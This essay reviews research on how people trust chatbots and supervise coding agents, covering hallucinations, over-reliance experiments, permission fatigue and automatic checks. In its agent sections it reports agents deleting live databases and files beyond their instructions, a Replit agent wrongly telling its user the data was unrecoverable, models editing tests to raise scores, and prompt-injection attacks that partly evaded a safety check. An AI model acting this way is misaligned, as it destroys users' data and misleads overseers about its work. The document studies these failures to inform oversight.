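Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, report that four language models gave wrong answers when asked which vehicle Monica, a character in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, drives. She drives a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo. GPT-5.5 answered that she rides a scooter, and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered that she relies on buses and lifts from other people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a 2016 Toyota Auris, citing an online database of cars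 in films. Step 3.5 Flash, from the Chinese company StepFun, gave a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that the car reflected her practical nature.

Any one of these answers could have come from someone who had just seen the film, so a reader has to compare them to see that at least three must be wrong.

A language model builds an answer piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. If its training text mentioned a fact often, the likely continuation is usually true. If not, some continuation is still more likely than the others, and the model may well produce it instead of stopping. The result can be a *hallucination*, plausible output that is false or unsupported by its source. For example, an invented court case has two parties, a year and a page number, like a real one. People often hesitate or stay vague when they are guessing, which listeners use as a clue, but a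 chatbot's guess can be as fluent and precise as its best-supported answer. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that users easily catch obvious hallucinations and that the convincing ones cause the trouble.

Chatbots also get easy questions wrong. A teacher can assume that a pupil who has mastered calculus can add fractions, but a language model that handles a hard task may fail at an easier one. Researchers call this the "jagged frontier". *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of systems that can summarize vast amounts of text and use dozens of languages but fail to count the letters in a common word. Individual gaps close as models improve, but an impressive answer to one question is still weak evidence that the next answer will be right.

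### An instrument reading or a person's word

Suppose a user reads in a chatbot's answer that a certain medicine is safe to take with alcohol. The user could treat this like a thermometer reading or like a pharmacist's advice. People trust a thermometer because someone has tested it against known temperatures and it works the same way every time. They trust a pharmacist because a pharmacist has training, can admit to not knowing, and has to answer for a mistake.

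The philosopher Richard Moran argued in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that telling people something means assuring them that it's true and taking responsibility for it. On this view, a chatbot's answer isn't testimony, because nobody has given that assurance. The model can't take responsibility, and the company usually warns that answers may be wrong.

Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller took a middle position in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), proposing the term "quasi-testimony" for machine output that works like testimony under some conditions, despite the differences between machines and people. One difference they listed was that machines kept to a script and a narrow context. Chatbots largely don't, which makes them seem more like people but worse as instruments. Someone who has tested a thermometer at 20 degrees and at 80 can trust it at 50, but testing a chatbot on history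 reveals little about its accuracy on medicines.

Long before chatbots, David Hume and Thomas Reid disagreed about whether listeners need evidence before they believe what they hear. Hume thought people believe witnesses because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts. Reid thought people are naturally disposed to believe what others tell them. A user following Hume would ask how often the chatbot has been right on similar questions. Reid's account may better describe what users do, if they extend the habit of believing people to anything that converses.

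The company can vouch for a model's test score, and a medical reference work's author can vouch for what it says about a medicine, but no one vouches for the chatbot's own statement until someone checks it.

### Puzzles with planted errors

Many users skip that check, even when it would take seconds. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which people solved puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

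Participants answered seven such puzzles and could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in a window on the same page. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants were free to ignore the model.

In Study 1, 121 of the 359 participants had no chatbot. The others had one and consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct advice and 79.8 per cent of its wrong advice.

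The second figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. The effect on accuracy is a better measure. Participants without a chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, including the puzzles on which they didn't consult it. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

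Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale. Confidence didn't fall significantly among those who happened to get more wrong advice.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*, in which people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it, as when they use a calculator. The distinction is useful, but the experiments can't measure it directly. Shaw and Nave counted a case as surrender if a participant consulted the chatbot and adopted its wrong answer, but some of these participants may have thought hard about the explanation and found it persuasive.

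People were more likely to follow wrong advice if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they did better on a short intelligence test.

In Study 2, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered their accuracy, but they followed wrong advice about as often as participants with unlimited time (72.3 against 74.6 per cent).

In Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0 per cent among participants who got neither pay for accuracy nor feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, 92.2 per cent of the time compared with 87.6 per cent.

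| Puzzles solved | No chatbot | Correct advice available | Wrong advice available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback helped at every point, but participants who had both still did almost 19 points worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. Because Shaw and Nave always combined the two, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

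### When people stop saying "I don't know"

The puzzles required an answer, but outside a laboratory people can often decline to give one, which can prevent harm. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether a chatbot affects this choice in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the space blank.

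Marcoccia and colleagues chose these questions because Step 3.5 Flash, the model that gave the advice, got them wrong almost every time. So a drop in "I don't know" answers can't mean that people have gained knowledge.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6 per cent. The live tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers from the same model. This time, people without AI declined 44 per cent of the questions and those who could consult it declined 3 per cent.

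Participants in these two experiments lost nothing for a wrong answer, so even a wild guess was reasonable. The other three experiments therefore included groups that gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Under these rules, answering makes money on average only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In the third of the five experiments, average confidence in these groups was 37.7 out of 100 without AI and 73.5 with it. The participants with AI therefore had good reason to answer, but only 17 per cent of their answers were correct.

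The fourth experiment reminded people of the payments before every question. Those without AI declined 41 per cent of the questions and got 27 per cent right, which works out at a loss of about 3 cents over the six questions. Those with AI declined 8 per cent, got 16 per cent right and lost about 36 cents.

With money at stake, people were somewhat more careful. They asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11 to 16 per cent. In the last experiment, the advice appeared unrequested, like an AI summary above search results. People who stood to lose money then declined to answer 7 per cent of questions, compared with 39 per cent without AI.

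Across the groups with no money at stake, participants got 27.5 per cent of the questions right without the chatbot and 9.2 per cent with it. Some of those who used it must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed.

### The case for following the advice

About half of the advice in Shaw and Nave's experiments was wrong, and almost all of it was wrong in Marcoccia and colleagues'. Real chatbots are wrong much less often on most questions. People who have found a chatbot reliable in daily life are sensible to follow it, but they will look careless in an experiment that secretly makes it unreliable. Shaw and Nave accept part of this, writing that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

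Shaw and Nave's own figures give the objection some support. In Study 1, participants with a chatbot that was wrong half the time solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 45.8 per cent for those without one. With the same habits, they would have matched those without a chatbot even if it had been right only about 36 per cent of the time. If it had been right 95 per cent of the time, the same habits would have produced about 69 per cent correct answers and following it every time would have produced 95 per cent, so the main mistake would have been consulting it too rarely.

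The feedback in Study 3 partly tests whether people followed wrong advice only because they believed the chatbot was reliable. If so, seeing it fail should have made them more suspicious of all its advice. Instead, they rejected more of the wrong advice and slightly less of the correct advice. They had apparently begun to check the answers, and many could tell which were wrong once they had a reason to try.

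That doesn't make their earlier behaviour foolish. Without pay, they lost nothing by giving a wrong answer, so even a short check may not have seemed worth the effort. A few errors also shouldn't cancel a long good record. If chatbots have given someone 18 right answers out of 20, and then give three right and three wrong, the total is still 21 out of 26. However, errors on the current kind of puzzle should count for more than successes elsewhere, and participants could check an answer to a puzzle like the bat and ball with one addition. Even with money at stake and the errors in plain view, they followed 58 per cent of the wrong advice they consulted.

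The objection therefore explains much of the behaviour, but not all of it. Trust that is reasonable on average also makes the rare wrong answers harder to catch, which is a problem for users when the question is important.

Other experiments found that people also reject good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants rejected about 28 per cent of its correct advice and 39 per cent of its wrong advice. That means at most 64 per cent of their final answers were right, fewer than if they had always followed the AI. Changing how the interface presented the advice made people follow it more often but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

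*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examined quiz teams that could get help from AI. The AI misled them in only 1.7 per cent of the cases where they started with the right answer, and they missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to benefit from it. Having their own answer to compare with the advice may have protected them. But when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the share of missed chances rose to 64.5 per cent.

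### What users learn from an error

Anthis and colleagues tested whether people lose more trust in a chatbot when it fails at something easy than when it fails at something hard. In the study, 577 US adults each watched a tool make ten attempts at drawing diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complicated ones.

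Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The experimenters picked a price at random, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. This gave participants a reason to bid what they thought a try was worth.

More errors lowered the bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be chance. People's expectations of how well AI would perform for them did fall slightly more after errors on easy diagrams.

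The bids also varied little with the number of errors. A 50-cent prize is worth 45 cents on average with a tool that succeeds nine times in ten, and 25 cents with one that succeeds half the time. The average bid fell by only 6 cents, although the value fell by 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected worse results than the examples showed. Even so, many seem to have undervalued the good tool much more than the bad one.

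The participants in this experiment also knew about every error, because the screen showed whether each diagram was right. Chatbot users learn only from the errors they notice, and a convincing wrong answer may even make them trust the chatbot more.

Many users try to guess which questions are too hard for a chatbot. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues described earlier, which used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, this guess was the strongest predictor of whether people agreed with an answer. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot did better when the chatbot was wrong but worse when it was right. People who felt familiar with the topic were more likely to agree with wrong answers, perhaps because a plausible error sounds right to someone who knows a little.

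### How people miss an error

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse and keyboard actions of 77 people as they worked with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The participants ranked items for survival on the moon and in a desert, summarized a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task.

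The researchers had planted errors in all three. In the article, sneezing flushes particles out of the nose, but in the chatbot's summary it flushes out cells. In the moon task, the chatbot could justify ranking matches highly by citing the shortage of oxygen, even though matches can't burn without it. It had instructions to defend its errors if anyone questioned them.

Five patterns of behaviour distinguished people who kept many of the errors from people who kept few:

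- When planning the trip, people who kept many errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept few did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
- People who kept few errors were more likely to read the task before turning to the chatbot. One reported already having an idea of what to write and adapting the chatbot's text to it.
- In the ranking task, people who kept many errors returned to the chatbot for each item. The others read its answer and then ranked the items on their own.
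- In the summary, people who kept few errors changed particular words and sentences, while the others moved large blocks of text.
- Some people paused, questioned the chatbot about an answer they doubted, and then accepted it.

The last group had noticed that something might be wrong, which is normally the hardest part of catching an error, but they raised their doubts with the chatbot that had given the answer. One participant wrote of discussing a disagreement with the chatbot, "and it convinced me". Such a discussion doesn't verify the answer, because it doesn't compare it with anything outside the chatbot. Getting the chatbot to change its answer wouldn't settle the matter either, since language models sometimes abandon correct answers when users object.

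These patterns don't prove that copying less would make someone catch more errors. People who knew more about the subject may have both copied less and noticed more, and the time limit encouraged people to rush. The observation about doubt came from a cluster of only nine people. Still, the habit of reading the task first fits the results from the quiz teams, who also had their own ideas before considering the AI's.

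### A friendly manner

Chatbots usually answer politely and often enthusiastically, and this may affect whether people believe them. Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a neutral chatbot and others a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional words. To keep the content the same, they had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers.

The warm manner roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as general trust in chatbots. The increase for correct answers was nearly as large but fell just short of statistical significance. Warmth therefore probably makes people more likely to agree with a chatbot whether or not it is right. It didn't significantly reduce the number of questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong.

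The experiment may understate the effect of a friendly manner, because participants rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.7 for the friendly one. Yazan and colleagues also cite research in which people found information more credible in a conversation than in static text, and an experiment in which users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse. A friendly manner is useful if it encourages people to ask a question they would be embarrassed to ask a person, but it doesn't indicate whether the answer is true.

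With either chatbot, most people checked all of the answers or none of them. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened a source other than AI for all six questions, and 63 never opened one.

### Medical questions

Errors matter more when people ask about their health. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) describes a test by the researcher Nicholas Tiller, who asked five AIs 250 health questions. Just over half of the answers were correct, and Tiller judged about one in five of the wrong ones, or nearly one in ten of all answers, to be dangerous.

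A chatbot can also do well in a test and still fail to help a patient, as Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues showed in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever sources they liked.

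Given the descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The models alone recommended the right course of action in 56.3 per cent of cases, and people using them chose it in fewer than 44.2 per cent. People using the models did no better than the control group on either measure.

Much of the loss occurred in the conversation. People left out symptoms that a doctor would have asked about, and they didn't always adopt the chatbot's correct suggestions. This differs from cognitive surrender, in which people accept too much. A user with a severe headache may describe it as bad without mentioning that it came on suddenly, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot could then give advice that is reasonable given the description but dangerous for the user. Checking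 that advice against a medical website wouldn't reveal the problem, because the error is in the user's description.

### Where newer models stand

All the chatbots in these experiments are now old, and newer models make fewer of the same mistakes. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all failed on Monica's car but got most of the other film questions right, and the leading companies have since released stronger models. Yazan and colleagues had planned to take all six of their questions from a public collection of questions that earlier models had got wrong, but current models could answer most of these, so the researchers had to write five themselves.

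Shaw and Nave planted their errors, so their results are about how people react to errors and don't depend on how good GPT-4o was. Bean and colleagues' results depend much more on the models, since a newer chatbot that asks about missing symptoms might do considerably better with the same patients.

Users of better models get fewer reminders to check for errors, as do owners of more reliable cars. The remaining errors are also likely to be hard to notice, because companies find and correct the obvious ones sooner.

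### The five questions

Chatbot users formally decide and act. In practice, a person who asks for an answer and copies it has left most of the decision to the chatbot, like a driver who follows a route planner at every turn.

Users may catch a chatbot's error when its answer contradicts something they already know, a source, or another model's answer. The wording of an answer does not reliably reveal an error, and asking the same chatbot whether it is sure is a weak check.

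The effort needed to check an answer properly varies more for chatbots than for any other product discussed so far. Adding up the price of a bat and a ball takes a few seconds and looking up a drug interaction takes a few minutes, but ruling out a serious illness may take a medical examination. Users who check every answer or none ignore these differences.

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does no harm until the user acts on it. An author who gets a wrong fact for a book draft has months to correct it. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone about a sudden headache, that person may have only hours, and will probably spend them resting instead of seeking a second opinion.

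## Software agents that act for the user

A software agent, unlike a chatbot, acts on the user's behalf. It can edit files, run programs, send messages or spend money, and the user may see the result only afterwards. Most of the evidence on how people supervise such agents comes from programming. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly half of agents' actions through Claude's public API.

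### One repair, from request to report

Suppose an online bookshop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but a customer complains about being charged for delivery on an order of exactly £50. The owner asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent is a language model with access to the shop's files and permission to run commands. It reads some code, generates a next step, carries it out and reads the result, then repeats these steps until it produces a final report.

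The agent finds a line that grants free delivery only above £50. It proposes to change that line, tidy the code around it and add a test. Once the owner accepts, the agent edits the files, asks permission to install testing software, runs the tests and reports that free delivery now works.

While tidying the code, the agent also made the program use the price before discounts to decide who gets free delivery. A customer with £60 of books and a £15 discount code now pays £45 and gets free delivery. The owner may not want that, but the request didn't mention discounts.

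| Where the owner can look | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A misunderstood request, before any code changes | Choices the plan doesn't mention, such as the discount rule |
| Permission request | A dangerous command, before it runs | Harm from a command that looks routine |
| Changed code | The discount rule, if the owner can read code | Effects on other parts of the program |
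| Tests | Results that differ from the expected ones | Anything nobody thought to test |
| Report | Whatever the agent includes | Whatever it leaves out or gets wrong |

A user can read the plan in a minute, but reading the changed code might take longer than making the repair by hand, especially if the agent has tidied twenty files.

Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) discuss choices like the discount rule in *(No) Separation of Concerns*. An agent that adds a feature may also decide how long the program keeps customers' data, and the person who approves the code may never have thought about it. They argue that approving a change is not the same as controlling it, and suggest that agents list every choice the request left open and that teams keep each change small enough for one person to read. This advice comes from philosophical writing about agents, and nobody has tested it with programming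 teams.

### What tests catch and what they miss

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. For the bookshop, the test could create an order of £50 and expect a delivery charge of zero. The old code fails and the new code passes. The test takes less than a second, the owner can repeat it after every later change, and the result doesn't depend on how convincing the agent's explanation is. Few of the facts in a chatbot's answer are this easy to check. Anthropic notes that checking work in law, medicine or finance may take far more effort.

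But a test is reliable only if its expected result is correct. If the agent also writes a test for discounts, the test will probably check for the same rule that the agent has just put into the code, so it will pass even if the rule is wrong. The two positions in the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot agreed for a similar reason. Tests can also miss security holes and problems that appear only with thousands of real customers.

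An agent can also make a test pass by changing the test. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which METR, an AI evaluation organization, found that leading models had modified tests or scoring code to raise their scores. A pass is weaker evidence if the agent could edit the test, so Cheong and colleagues recommend making a named person responsible for the test files.

### Five roles for the user

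*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by what the user still has to do. Its example products date from June 2025.

| User's role | What the bookshop's owner would do | Example products |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plan the repair and call on the agent for single pieces of it | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| Collaborator | Share the work, edit the agent's code, take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
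| Consultant | Answer questions about shop policy and request changes | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| Approver | Respond when the agent gets stuck or reaches a risky step | Devin, Manus |
| Observer | Read the log and, if necessary, switch the agent off | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

The products in which the user is an observer are research systems. An agent in these products has no way to receive help, though it can still ask for help when the user has any of the other roles.

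Many products now let users take on several of these roles. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user who comments on a plan is a consultant, and one who answers permission requests is an approver. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which an automatic check reviews each action, and the user is still an approver but is asked about few of them. Users can also turn permission requests off. They are then almost observers, though they can still interrupt and redirect the agent. This range supports Feng and colleagues' main argument, that autonomy is a design decision and doesn't simply follow from a model's capability.

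Another scale, in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025), has eight dimensions. The scale in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of a program's operation the model controls, and its top level is a model that creates and runs new code. The bookshop's agent could reach that level and still rank low on Feng and colleagues' scale if the owner approved every command.

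### Small error rates over many steps

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nothing corrects the failures, then *n* steps all succeed with probability *pⁿ*. At 99 per cent per step, 50 steps all succeed about 61 per cent of the time.

| Steps | 99% success per step | 99.8% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 90% |
| 200 | 13% | 67% |

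An agent can cut its failure rate from 1 per cent of steps (the middle column) to 0.2 per cent (the right-hand column) without a better model, if it finds and repairs four out of five failures by running tests.

Real steps aren't independent. Some errors don't affect the result, so the table can be too pessimistic. But one wrong assumption at the start can spoil everything after it, even if the agent performs every later step correctly. If the bookshop's agent went on to update invoices and refunds, it could build the discount rule into those too. The owner could have corrected the assumption with one sentence when reading the plan, but would later have to trace it through three parts of the program.

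### Permission requests become a habit

A permission request gives the user a chance to stop a harmful step before it happens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. That doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code showed them, so they were willing to say no. At some point, 62 per cent of them had also bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

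Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

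The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check let through, so using both would have raised the number stopped only slightly, to 943.

A tired approver can spend many hours answering requests for each dangerous command they stop. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and a programmer answers 100 requests a day, at five seconds each. A dangerous command comes up about every 100 working days. At a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, the programmer stops one roughly every three years, after about 100 hours of answering requests. That could still be worthwhile if the command would have destroyed the company's data, but an automatic check would probably have stopped it without taking any of the programmer's time.

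Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to justify a change to it. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than someone working on a real project. The catch rate also leaves out false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would score 100 per cent. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

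The blogger Simon Willison agrees that constant requests don't make people safe, but points out that the check still missed 11 per cent. He worries more about *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file that it reads. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 such attacks ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Another company, Apollo Research, wrote several kinds of attack to find the check's weaknesses, and 7 per cent got through even after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

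### Watching instead of approving

Users can also let an agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic found in February 2026 that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

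Anthropic concluded that experienced users still supervised the agent but did so differently. This is plausible, as about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or a correction. But experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more intervention. Interruptions also reveal only the problems users noticed, not how many errors they missed.

Watching an agent works best when its turns are short, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In the studies Bainbridge cited, people stayed attentive for only half an hour. Some companies don't expect anyone to watch. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the results in the morning.

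### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that the deletion took nine seconds.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, the company that hosted the database, writes that nobody had told the agent to delete anything. It was working on an unrelated problem and generated the deletion as a step towards fixing it. It found an access token, a kind of digital key, on the user's computer. The token gave access to the customer's whole account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. The agent then sent Railway a single command.

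The agent deleted the data through an older route that carried out deletions at once, whereas a person using Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and that the command also wiped the backups. But according to Abdelwahab, the backups only appeared to be unavailable, and Railway recovered all the data. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the older route.

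No user could realistically have noticed and stopped the deletion in nine seconds. A token with narrower permissions could have prevented it without anyone watching. The delay gives the user two days to notice, which is plenty for a database that customers use every hour but perhaps not for an archive that nobody opens until the end of the year.

Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent (about one in 125) of agents' actions through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification of the actions. As the PocketOS case illustrates, the same deletion can be reversible or irreversible depending on how it is done, and a permission request may not include this information.

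### When the agent reports on its own work

The user may read only the agent's report. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, whose product builds software from plain-language requests, deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. After the deletion, the agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Lemkin later said he should have challenged the agent's statement. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and developing a mode in which the agent can only plan.

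When Lemkin questioned the agent, it also produced an apology and wrote that it had panicked. Such explanations are poor evidence of what went wrong, because the agent can hallucinate them, as it can any other answer. A log of the commands the agent ran is more reliable.

An agent can report its error accurately but too late for the user to prevent the damage. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an agent that was cleaning up a test copy of a programmer's files in 2026. Some folders in the copy pointed to the originals. The agent followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, then told the programmer that it had broken something. The account comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

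Users can also misjudge how much AI helps them. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial in which 16 programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it.

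That result is out of date as a measure of speed. In a follow-up, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR estimated that programmers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits 4 per cent less, though both estimates were consistent with no gain. The true gain was probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The first trial still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether a product is saving them time, even on work they know well.

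### How much to leave to an agent

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They reason that more can go wrong as users give up more control, and that an agent free to run any code could override the people in charge of it. They prefer agents that leave people some control. The PocketOS deletion fits their warning, since the agent used a key that nobody had meant to give it for that purpose. However, their argument depends on how well the remaining control works. An agent that asks permission for every command is formally under human control, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved about six out of seven dangerous commands.

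Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, because they would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants people to be able to intervene when it matters. Its later experiment supports the claim about approvals. The company also reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, though this may be because keener users adopted it first. Gwern's old forecast that people would drop slow human approvals looks right for routine commands.

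Mitchell and colleagues and Anthropic both want people to be able to step in, but they differ over how much of the checking a machine can take over. The evidence favours automatic checks for routine commands, because people were much worse at checking them. That doesn't mean users can stop checking altogether. An automatic check can detect a command that would delete a database, but it can't determine whether the bookshop's owner wants free delivery to depend on the discounted price. Users probably get more from reading the plan, limiting the agent's access and reviewing irreversible steps than from answering a hundred requests for approval a day.

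### The five questions

The user sets the goal, and the agent decides most of the steps towards it, including some the user would have wanted to decide. The agent also carries out those steps, within the access the user has given it. Responsibility for those actions is a legal question.

An error may show up in the agent's plan, a permission request, the changed code or a failed test. The agent's report can also mention an error, but a report that mentions none is not evidence that everything went well.

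Reading a plan or running existing tests takes very little time. Reviewing a large code change can take hours, and judging a research result may require repeating the research. A single permission request is quick to check, but by the hundredth, people have largely stopped reading them.

How soon a mistake does harm depends mostly on where the agent works. A mistake in a separate copy of the bookshop's code does nothing until the owner puts that copy into use. On the live site, the same mistake could give the first customer with a discount code free delivery within minutes, and the owner might not notice until the end-of-month accounts.

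## Experiments with warnings, sources and other aids to checking

Companies usually put a warning under a chatbot's answers that it can make mistakes. Many chatbots also link to sources, explain their answers or word some of them as uncertain. These aids may help users catch wrong answers, though they don't make a given answer more accurate. Researchers have tested these aids, mostly by showing people wrong answers and counting how many they accept.

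### Doubting, checking and acting

In their review of this research, Blanchard and colleagues treat doubting an answer, checking it, and changing what one does as three separate steps. For example, a hotel's chatbot might tell a guest that cancellation is free until noon on the day of arrival. The guest finds this oddly generous, looks up the booking conditions, sees that the deadline is 48 hours earlier, and cancels in time.

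Each step can fail on its own. The guest may doubt the answer but not bother to look, or may look but read the conditions for a different type of room. The review therefore also separates attempting a check from succeeding at it. A guest may reject the answer without checking and happen to be right.

All 18 studies in the review's main table examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two examine doubt. Reliance is the easiest to measure, since a participant either submits the wrong answer or doesn't. Researchers have to record clicks and searches to measure checking. Doubt is even harder to measure, because asking people whether they doubt an answer may make them suspicious of it.

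This makes failures hard to interpret. If a warning doesn't change how many people accept wrong answers, perhaps nobody read it, or people became suspicious but had no practical way to check, or they checked and missed the error. A company would need a more prominent warning in the first case, a link to a source in the second and a clearer source in the third. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, described in the review, discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of its specific false claims.

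In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) measured people's opinions of an answer rather than what they did with it. In June 2025 they showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong, such as one that recommended watering a snake plant every day and another that gave five times the correct starting dose of the drug. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated the correct answers 3.78 on average and the wrong ones 3.63. Among those who saw some indication of the chatbot's confidence, high confidence raised the rating from 3.62 to 3.77, about as much as being correct did.

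Warren and colleagues found that people were more sceptical of the medical answers but not noticeably better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues had pointed out in June 2026 that no study in their review compared subjects in this way. The Warren comparison, published that October, can't show whether the extra doubt would have led anyone to check.

### General warnings

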